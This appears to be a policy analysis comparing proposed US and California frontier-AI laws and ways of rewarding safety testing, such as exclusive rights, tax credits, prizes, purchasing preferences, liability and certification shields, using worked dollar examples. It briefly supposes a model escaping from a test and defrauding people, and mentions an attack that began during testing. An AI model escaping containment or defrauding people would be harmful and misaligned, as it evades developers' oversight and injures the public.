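The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would impose federal duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In BillTrack50's summary of the bill, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo yearly independent audits and report on new models before deploying them. The very largest would also need a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER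 Act Section by Section* (2026).

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this power covers development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could act before a dangerous model went on sale.

The bill's penalties would be better at stopping a release than at making developers test thoroughly. PolicyRisk gives a maximum of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order and $1 million a day for most other violations. In the example, a developer that defied an order for a month could pay $300 million to avoid losing $200 million. But a single testing violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million. With a 40% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be at most $146 million, less than the $250 million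 the developer could gain.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a separate bill. It would give developers a duty of care to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block some unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

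Anthropic's draft bill also requires testing and independent evaluation, but it leaves suspensions to a federal judge, which would make it much harder to repeat what happened to Fable 5. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
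|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on safety | Yearly audits, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Duty of care, with the details of testing unsettled | Testing by developers and periodic independent evaluation |
| Disclosure | Public framework, reports on new models, incident reports | Possibly proof of reasonable steps, on request | Framework, reports on new models, incident reports |
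| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Government, subject to challenge in court | Federal judge |
| State laws | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

None of the published accounts of these three proposals mentions an exclusive right for developers that test well. The bills closest to prior approval, the American AI Security Act and the Sanders–Casar bill, aren't known to offer one either.

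The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but not those that happen during red-teaming or other structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Developers would therefore have less reason to fear what a test might uncover. But the exemption might also have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

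The future of all these proposals is uncertain. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She had published an outline but not the full text by 29 November.

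Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will also need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate. They will need many more to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. But Cruz says he hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

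### A minimum for everyone and a reward for more

Regulation and incentives can be combined. The law could require a minimum level of testing from every frontier developer, and the government could reward testing beyond it. Even careless developers would then have to run the basic tests, and the reward would give careful ones a reason to do more.

Suppose every developer has to spend a month on basic tests, and one can earn an exclusive right by spending another $20 million and two more weeks on extra work. Its rivals don't have to wait those two weeks, so the delay costs it the full $100 million, bringing the total cost of the extra work to $120 million. With the same 80% chance of success, the right has to last 0.6 months to cover that cost. If developers that cheat lose the right one time in five, it has to last 2.4 months to deter cheating. Without the compulsory minimum, the figures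 were 1.25 and five months.

Even 2.4 months is a long time to keep out rivals that have met the legal standard. If models need approval, the government could instead reward extra testing with a faster review. Extra tests that cost $20 million and cause no delay would pay for themselves if the review were three days shorter. Customers would get the model sooner, and no rival would have to leave the market. The regulator would have less time to check the results, so it should offer faster reviews only to developers whose earlier reports proved accurate, and stop offering them to any that cheat.

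The reward should be only for work beyond the legal minimum, unlike American paediatric exclusivity, which can reward companies for studies that the law already requires. The minimum should also rise as methods improve. Once a few developers have shown that a new test is useful and affordable, the regulator can require it of everyone. The pioneers would then lose the reward for that test, but they would have more experience running it than their rivals.

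The FRONTIER Act would provide much of the compulsory part, including licensed verifiers who could check the extra tests. But it wouldn't require a review before every release, so there would be no waiting time to shorten. It also wouldn't let the government hold back a safe model to benefit a competitor. Congress would have to add one of those powers before either reward could work.

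## Compared with subsidies, prizes and public purchasing

A government can also pay for safety testing in cash. Rivals can still sell their models, so customers keep their choice of supplier, but taxpayers fund the testing.

Tax credits and grants help cover the cost of the work whatever the result, while prizes and purchase commitments pay only if it succeeds. In the hypothetical example, testing and a month's delay cost a developer $250 million, and the developer has an 80% chance of meeting the government's conditions. A $250 million grant would cover those costs, but the government would pay even if the work fell short. A prize would have to be $312.5 million to cover them on average, because the developer has only an 80% chance of winning it. The average cost to taxpayers is $250 million with either the grant or the prize. The prize gives the developer more reason to do the work well,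 but a small company may struggle to fund the work upfront.

### Tax credits for safety work

American companies can already deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, and claim a tax credit for research spending above a historical benchmark. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research puts that credit at 11.1% to 15.8% of the excess.

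*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a separate tax credit for AI safety research. They write that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. The credit would make safety research more profitable without making capability research less so, which they think suits a government preoccupied with beating China. Under their proposal, the government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. A 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025).

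Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed that draft. Qualifying spending included testing systems against attacks, research on alignment and interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs), and training staff in secure design. The categories would start broad, and the government would refine them as the field matured.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), a draft, would have companies document their safety work in detail, according to a summary on Arbel's website. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would check claims using industry benchmarks and its experience of judging research claims. Arbel says the later article sets out attestation and audit mechanisms to separate real safety work from general capability research. Narotzki reports that the two scholars recognise the IRS may need retraining or outside experts.

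ARI proposed a similar credit, at 25%, in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). A developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on managing risks. The credit would expire after ten years. ARI planned to push Republicans to include it in the 2025 budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

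*AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's explanation of the plan by Haykel, gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying work, which would receive a $10 million credit. Haykel describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the 21% federal rate, that exemption would save the developer only $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

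The requirement to spend more each year causes a bigger problem, because Haykel applies the credit to the whole $40 million. A developer that had spent $39 million the year before would get $10 million for adding $1 million of work, while one that had spent $41 million would get nothing. Developers would have reason to raise spending a little each year and avoid large one-off trials. Paying only for the increase, as the existing research credit does, would at least remove the windfall.

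A developer without taxable profits couldn't use an ordinary tax credit straight away. This could affect a company like Anthropic, which made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting such companies transfer it.

### Whether a credit would change decisions

Frontier developers can clearly afford to test, but Arbel argues in his 2026 essay that a subsidy could still change how they spend their money. He says the orphan-drug tax credit also went to rich companies, and worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. To show that there is room for the same shift in AI, he notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but left it with 1% to 2%.

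Rich companies do respond to relative costs, but a modest credit changes only close decisions. A $20 million round of testing might be worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the developer. A 25% credit would lower the developer's cost to $15 million, which is still more than the testing is worth to it. The credit would have to be 50% for the developer to break even.

A credit for testing expenses does even less to offset the cost of delay. In the hypothetical example, a 20% credit on $50 million of testing saves the developer $10 million but doesn't reduce the $200 million cost of delay. To cover the remaining $240 million, an exclusive right would have to last 1.2 months, about a day and a half less than the 1.25 months needed without the credit.

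Safety teams may be shorter of computing power than of money. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's safety team, wrote when he resigned that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". A tax credit helps such a team only if it leads the company to move chips from other work.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models which uses of computing power should be cut to make room for safety research. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers sacrifices less value if they would get more than 63.5% of it once the takeoff period ended. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too. Gan cites one developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went on things other than paying customers, and concludes that taking computing power from capability research would sacrifice less value in that developer's case. A tax credit leaves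 the choice to the developer, which may be reluctant to slow its own research.

The IRS would also have to decide what counts as safety work. Arbel acknowledges that this is hard, since many safety benchmarks appear to track a model's general capabilities. But he argues that it would be "economically irrational" for companies to design elaborate schemes to redirect modest safety subsidies towards capability research, because they already have enough incentive to improve capabilities and would risk their reputations.

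That is a reasonable argument against diverting money from safety teams, but a developer could profit from relabelling other work as safety research without moving any money. Suppose it relabels $50 million of training that it would do anyway. A 20% credit would pay it $10 million. If the IRS has a one-in-five chance of catching this and only reclaims the credit, the developer's expected loss is $2 million. To deter it, the total penalty, including the reclaimed credit, would have to be at least $50 million. The developer could do this simply by reading a broad definition generously. Limiting the credit to named tests and requiring invoices from outside evaluators would leave less room for this.

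### Credits for users and public purchasing

Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for people and businesses that buy certified AI services, such as a 10% tax credit per token. Certification would cover properties such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and officials would update the requirements once or twice a year. He bases the idea on American credits for energy-efficient products, which he says led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products. Foreign AI developers could also qualify, whereas an exclusive right gives them a reason to test only if they can win it.

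A 10% credit on everything Anthropic sold would cost $8.1 billion a year at its October 2026 rate of sales. Many foreign customers couldn't claim the credit, but it would still cost far more than testing. Once every leading developer was certified, the credit would give none of them an advantage over the others, and taxpayers would be paying mainly to keep developers afraid of losing certification.

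Preference in public purchasing costs the government much less than subsidies or prizes, unless it ends up with a worse or more expensive model. Under Arbel's "AI Safety Charter", companies that led on safety would get priority consideration for federal contracts, along with faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research.

The value of a preference depends on how much the government buys. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit and the chance of success is 80%, the preference would have to offer $625 million of new federal business to cover the $250 million cost of testing and delay. Arbel points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a market leader.

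A purchase commitment makes the reward more certain, because the government promises to buy a set amount of anything that meets its specification. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of this use of purchasing power. For AI, the government could promise $625 million of business to a developer that completed specified tests. This would cost taxpayers little if agencies needed the service anyway, but a developer that expected to win the business without the commitment would have little reason to do the extra testing.

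### Prizes and grants for shared methods

Arbel proposes a prize without cash, a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal". It would go to perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He compares it to the Baldrige award for quality, which also carries no cash. An analysis commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated that the Baldrige award's benefits were about 820 times its costs.

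He also cites a workplace safety scheme that gives participants a flag to fly. Their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages, but this is weak evidence that recognition makes workplaces safer, because safe workplaces are the most likely to join. A medal seems unlikely to persuade a developer to give up $200 million. It might still help the developer recruit, which Amodei considers one of the rewards of being careful.

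Cash prizes seem more useful for developing new test methods than for testing a particular model. Officials could describe what a better test must do without knowing who could build it, and require the winner to publish the method. A prize for finishing first would start a race to invent a test, which is much less dangerous than a race to release a model.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the usual case for using grants when officials can't describe the result they want. Exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors, so companies probably do too little of it. A grant pays for the attempt and can still require publication.

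### Cheap computing power and the "safety tax"

A subsidy that isn't tied to safety can make matters worse. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study the effects of giving AI developers cheaper computing power that they can use for anything. They focus on the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

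In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning the race, while a disaster hurts every developer. Performance and safety are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

where X_p and X_s are the computing power spent on each, A and B measure the developer's productivity, and α and β measure how much extra computing helps. The last term, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The developer's chance of avoiding a disaster is s / (1 + s).

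When developers are identical, cheaper computing raises the risk of disaster if θ is greater than α / β and lowers it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and all of them respond to lower prices by doubling both kinds of spending. Each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster then rises to 91.5% if θ is 0.5, but falls to 86.4% if θ is 2.

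Subsidising only one developer can also raise the risk, unless the subsidy is so large that rivals can hardly compete. The favoured developer can then concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this result strictly holds only if the developer wants better performance solely in order to win. An exclusive right offers the same relief from competition as a very large subsidy.

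Subsidizing the more careful developer isn't reliably safer either. If it is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the subsidy often increases the risk, since the rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many sets of values but did not prove them. They leave to future work the study of discounts given in return for a promised level of safety.

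Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find in a working paper that extra resources may improve safety when there are few developers. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. That would amount to capping the number of licences and subsidising the licence holders.

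Subsidies for safety work itself look better in Tsoy's model of suppliers and their business customers, where they raise both safety investment and profits. Audits and fines also raise investment but reduce profits. However, the subsidy has to go to the right company. Subsidizing the supplier doesn't increase total safety work if the firms that build products on its AI model still do some themselves, because they respond by doing less. This may not hold for catastrophic risks, which Tsoy's model leaves out.

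### Choosing between cash and exclusivity

| | Who pays | What earns the reward | How the government withdraws it | Sharing of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Spending that fits a legal definition | Audits the claim and reclaims the money | A possible condition, as in ARI's plan |
| Grant | Taxpayers | A project that officials choose | Stops the next instalment | Easy to require |
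| Prize | Taxpayers | A result that officials define in advance | Refuses to pay, but has little power afterwards | Easy to require |
| Purchase commitment | Taxpayers, who get a product in return | A product that meets the specification | Rejects the product | A possible condition |
| Credit for users | Taxpayers | Sales of certified models | Revokes the certificate | Only what certification requires |
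| Purchasing preference | Taxpayers, if the model is worse or dearer | Priority for federal contracts | Buys elsewhere when the contract ends | A possible condition |
| Exclusive right | Customers and excluded rivals | Sales by a developer that did the tests | Ends the right early | Discouraged, unless the law requires it |

If the government has $250 million to spend, it can pay for the same testing that an exclusive right would encourage, without forcing anyone out of the market. Customers would avoid higher prices and could still choose a rival's better model. The government could also pay several developers at once, so none would have to hurry to qualify first.

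Paying developers in cash doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. In the example, a developer must still stand to lose $1.25 billion by cheating if it is to stay honest. Taking back the $250 million payment would cover only a fifth of that, but a $1 billion bond could cover the rest.

The best argument for exclusivity is that public money is short. One payment of $250 million is almost 17 times the annual operating budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If four developers each tested three models a year, the payments would total $3 billion annually. Congress might refuse to spend that much but agree to exclusivity, because its cost would fall on customers and not appear in the budget.

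Exclusivity can also help when officials don't know what the work is worth. They have to choose the size of a prize in advance, whereas an exclusive right earns its holder little if nobody wants the product. This argument is stronger for inventions than for testing. Sales reflect how much customers value a model, which is at best a rough guide to the value of testing it. The two are related because an unsafe model can do more harm if it has many users.

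A government with some money could combine cash with exclusivity, paying each developer's $50 million test bill and using exclusivity only to cover the cost of delay. The large and small developers in the earlier example would then each need a right lasting one month, because delay costs each of them in proportion to its sales. Without the cash, the right would have to last 3.5 months to attract both. The government would therefore spend $100 million to give customers two and a half more months of competition, and each developer would still have to post a bond to deter cheating.

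## Compared with liability and liability shields

Liability law gives developers a reason to test without offering them a reward. If a developer expects to pay for the harm its model causes, every accident that testing prevents saves it money. Courts decide after an accident whether the developer owes damages, so no official has to specify the tests in advance or choose which rivals to exclude.

American developers already face some of this pressure from tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else's wrongful act (a tort) injures them or causes them to lose property. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes tort liability as the country's default way of governing frontier AI, although courts and legislatures have not settled how far that liability extends.

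A liability shield instead rewards good testing with protection from lawsuits. It is the existing mechanism most similar to conditional exclusivity, because a developer earns a legal privilege by meeting a condition and can lose it. Unlike exclusivity, however, a shield does not keep rivals out of the market.

### When damages are enough

Suppose a round of testing costs $200 million, including the cost of delay, and cuts the chance of a $500 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The testing is worth $500 million to society. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A developer that could pay in full would save $500 million in expected damages by testing, so it would test.

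Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what it might owe. A developer with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, however much it owes. Testing saves it only $100 million, less than the testing costs, so it doesn't test.

In papers from 1984 and 1986, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability gives companies too little reason to take care when the harm could exceed their assets, or when they might not be sued successfully. Victims may not know who harmed them, may each have lost too little to sue, or may be unable to prove the cause. These problems strengthen the case for safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Shavell also saw advantages in liability, because companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do, and courts deal only with accidents that happen.

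The table shows how much the developer in the example would save by testing, depending on its assets and its chance of having to pay after an accident.

| Developer's assets | Certain to pay | 50% chance of paying | 25% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $150 million | $75 million |
| $500 billion or more | $500 million | $250 million | $125 million |

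Testing pays for itself in only three of the nine cases. The right-hand columns may be realistic for some of the worst misuse. If a group used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which model it used, or whether it would have succeeded without one.

Negligence law can work better than strict liability for a developer with limited assets, because the developer owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the $200 million round of testing as reasonable care, testing removes all of the developer's liability instead of half. The developer with $100 billion would then save $200 million in liability, which equals the cost of the testing.

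Using negligence law to encourage testing depends on judges and juries being able to tell good testing from bad, which even specialists find difficult. Negligence law can also make developers wary of what they might find, because if they discover a danger and release the model anyway, their own test reports become evidence against them.

### A developer that expects no accident

Damages are also a weak deterrent to a developer that believes its model is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about how much its AI will harm people other than its users.

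Their model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its AI to everyone or try it on a limited group. They call this beta testing and use the term to cover red-teaming as well. The chance that a trial produces useful information is

π = (μ / κ)^α

where μ is the number of people in the trial, κ is the number needed to be sure of learning something, and α measures how quickly the chance grows with the size of the trial. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of producing information. In the second period, the developer uses whatever it has learned to decide whether to release the AI or withdraw it.

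Suppose, with invented numbers, that users would pay $7 each for the AI. The developer expects each user's use to cause $4 of harm to other people, while society expects $10. Even if the developer has to pay for all the harm that occurs, it expects to make $3 per user, so it releases the AI to everyone immediately. Society expects to lose $3 per user and would prefer to start with a trial.

The government could correct for this by charging two and a half times the actual harm, but only if it knew what the developer believed. Guerreiro and colleagues assume it doesn't, and show that charging for actual harm then fails to produce the right decisions about either testing or release. A tax based on expected harm can correct the release decision, but may lead to too much experimentation.

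The proposed solution is a form of approval regulation. The regulator either allows release or orders a trial of a particular size and uses the results to decide whether the developer can release the AI to everyone.

This result treats society's beliefs as the correct standard, so it is less persuasive if the developer knows more than society does. The model also assumes that there are no competing developers and that the developer can undo a release with no lasting effects. A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight AI model, and withdrawing a closed one wouldn't undo a catastrophe.

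Exclusivity gives developers a reason to test even when they are too optimistic about their models' safety. A developer that is certain its model is harmless may ignore the threat of damages, but it will still want a right that brings in an extra $250 million a month.

### Punitive damages and insurance

Some possible disasters are uninsurable because they would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, or because no working courts might be left to award damages. To make developers pay for these risks, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts be allowed to add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller accident that shows it was also running an uninsurable risk. Courts could do this even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

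In the example, the developer with $100 billion could not pay $400 billion of the damage from the worst accident. Without testing, that accident has a 0.2% chance, so the expected unpaid damage is $800 million. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 2% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage, and testing halves this chance too. To make up the shortfall, a court would have to add $40 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. Testing would then save the developer about $500 million in expected damages, roughly what it is worth to society.

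The punitive award would be 400 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so this one would face a serious challenge. A court setting the award would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hadn't happened. And the method does nothing if the first accident with a particular cause is the catastrophe itself.

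Compulsory insurance could give the developer more to lose by not testing, even before an accident. Suppose the law required the developer to insure against a further $200 billion of damage beyond its own assets. A premium equal to the expected payout would be $400 million without testing and $200 million with it. Testing would therefore save the developer $200 million on its premium and $100 million in its own expected losses, enough to pay for the testing.

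Companies have little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily. As Shavell pointed out, a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do would be buying protection against losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this moral hazard and examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. An insurer becomes another evaluator, with its own money at risk, because it can monitor a developer, charge more for poor practice, refuse cover or reject a claim after gross negligence.

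The article argues that this has considerable potential in frontier AI, especially for catastrophes. It recommends a compulsory scheme built around one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it covers). The scheme would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a single developer sets up to cover itself. The author works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

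The main problems it lists at frontier developers are overconfidence, the race for market share, underinvestment in safety research, and the damage one company's accident does to the whole industry's reputation. It does not include a shortage of money among them. That omission is plausible for ordinary lawsuits, since Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public and could pay very large awards.

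A developer can be rich enough to take ordinary lawsuits seriously and still be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owes, after the kind of catastrophe that most concerns governments. Anthropic's stock-market value of $1.5 trillion is three times the damage in the example, but much of that value reflects the future profits investors expect. A catastrophe could wipe out those profits, and victims generally can't make shareholders pay the company's debts.

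Insurers could not easily cover the whole gap either. A specialised insurer with a handful of customers would have no claims history to help it judge whether a risk was 0.1% or 0.2%, though it could still insist on thorough testing before offering cover.

### Ball's shield for certified developers

Ball wants to replace part of tort liability with private certification. His scheme builds on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that governments license competing private regulators.

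A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards for safety and security. Developers could choose a body, seek its certification and undergo annual audits. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It could still face claims over its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

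A developer would lose protection for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Its certifier could also withdraw protection if the developer broke the rules. If a certifier ignored breaches, the commission could revoke its licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since a disaster caused by one of its customers could lead to all the others losing protection.

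Collective punishment might lead developers to watch each other more closely, but it would also make the penalty harder to use. A commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered most of the industry, because careful developers would suffer along with the one at fault. Developers might therefore feel safer with a popular certifier.

Ball's case for the shield rests partly on how the law treats other technologies. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become just as basic a platform. He also argues that lawyers go after the company with the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, regardless of its share of the blame.

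He points out that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He also worries that a single bad ruling could hold up American AI development for months.

These are reasonable complaints about the courts, but the comparison with telephones is weak. A phone company can do little to make its network less useful to a fraudster, but a developer can test whether its model helps people build weapons and train it to refuse. Ball himself lists resistance to jailbreaks among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility.

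### The objections in California

California considered a similar shield in Senate Bill 813. The March 2025 version would have let the state's Attorney General choose private certifiers. If one of them had certified a model at the time of an injury, defendants would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill went further than Ball's proposal because it covered accidents as well as misuse, and protected companies that used the model as well as its developer.

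The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

The analysis also warned that certified developers would have little financial reason to look for new risks or do more than the certifier required. Companies using certified models might avoid investigating problems so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose. Certifiers would compete for customers and might lower their standards.

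The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that developers didn't need a special defence. A company can already tell a court that it followed a good safety standard. They saw no reason for victims to lose their claims if the certifier's standard was poor.

Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. A group of academics and other AI experts supported it, arguing that independent specialists could update standards faster than a traditional agency.

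Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball lists himself as a fellow there, though he says his paper represents only his own views. Fathom's interest doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a good reason for legislators themselves to design the controls on certifiers.

### What Senate Bill 813 gives developers

No shield survived in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The legislature weakened the protection and then removed it.

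In committee in April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the victim could present evidence that it had not. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

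The presumption seems to have disappeared in January 2026, when amendments rebuilt the bill around a state commission and "independent verification organizations". An earlier summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the presumption, but the later ones do not. In July, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) set out an amendment that gave audits a much smaller role in court. According to the software industry group BSA, amendments in August also removed the commission and the plan for state safety standards.

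The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. The state doesn't certify developers or their models. Developers don't have to hire these auditors. If they do, they can pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore cite its audit, but the court doesn't have to presume that the developer took due care. Even without the law, a developer could probably have used a good audit in its defence, as the Consumer Attorneys' argument implies.

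In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The law may help developers find competent auditors, but it offers them almost no legal reward for hiring one.

### Who would earn a shield

A full shield would be worth most to the developers most exposed to lawsuits. The table uses the earlier example of a $200 million round of testing and assumes that liability is strict, that payment after an accident is certain, and that the shield covers the whole accident.

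| Developer's assets | Saved by testing without a shield | Saved by testing and earning a shield |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $150 billion | $150 million | $300 million |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $600 million |
| $500 billion or more | $500 million | $1 billion |

The shield changes the decision about testing only for developers with between $100 billion and $200 billion. Richer developers would have tested anyway, and poorer ones still don't find testing worthwhile. For the richest, half of the $1 billion is a windfall at the expense of possible victims.

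The table probably overstates the value of a shield where negligence law applies, because a developer that has tested carefully already has a good chance of winning in court. The shield would mainly spare it legal costs and uncertainty. The shield is worth even less if victims would struggle to prove their case anyway.

A shield can also discourage testing beyond the certifier's standard. Suppose another $50 million of testing would cut the chance of the accident from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is worth $250 million to society. The extra testing would reduce expected liability by $250 million for a developer with $500 billion and no shield, but a developer with a full shield would save nothing. Victims could still sue the holder of an exclusive right, so the holder would still have that reason to do the extra testing.

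| | Liability shield | Exclusive right |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Victims who would otherwise have won damages | Customers and excluded rivals |
| Who gains most | Developers with the most to lose in court | Developers with the most sales |
| How many can hold it | All that qualify | One or a few |
| What reduces its value | A low chance of successful lawsuits | Better models and open-weight rivals |
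| Effect on liability | Replaces some or all of it | Leaves it in place |

The liability shield has advantages for competition. Because every developer can earn one, nobody has to rush to qualify first. A shield also keeps its value after a better model appears, as long as people still use the old model and might sue over it. Even the developer of an open-weight model might want a shield, since it can't monitor what people do with its model.

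The threat of losing a shield, however, may be too weak to prevent cheating. In the example, a developer that fakes its tests saves $200 million and leaves the chance of an accident at 0.2%. If it has $500 billion in assets, losing the shield exposes it to $1 billion of expected damages, so a 20% chance of forfeiture would just cancel the saving. If it has $100 billion, the same chance costs it only $40 million in expected damages. Forfeiting five months of exclusivity would cost $1.25 billion in the earlier example, whatever the developer's assets.

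Forfeiture can deter developers only if it also covers harm that has already happened. Under the March 2025 version of Senate Bill 813, the defence depended only on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury. A developer whose poor testing came to light after an accident could have kept its defence, unless the misconduct was intentional.

A narrower shield would preserve more of a developer's incentive to prevent catastrophes. Ball suggests that protection could stop at $500 million of property damage or at a certain number of deaths. Above that limit, the developer would have either no protection or only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

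If the shield didn't cover damages above the limit, the developer with $100 billion would still save $100 million in expected damages by testing against the $500 billion accident. Testing would then break even if the shield saved the developer only another $100 million in smaller claims and legal costs. Victims of smaller harms would still lose their right to damages, so the government could require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund.
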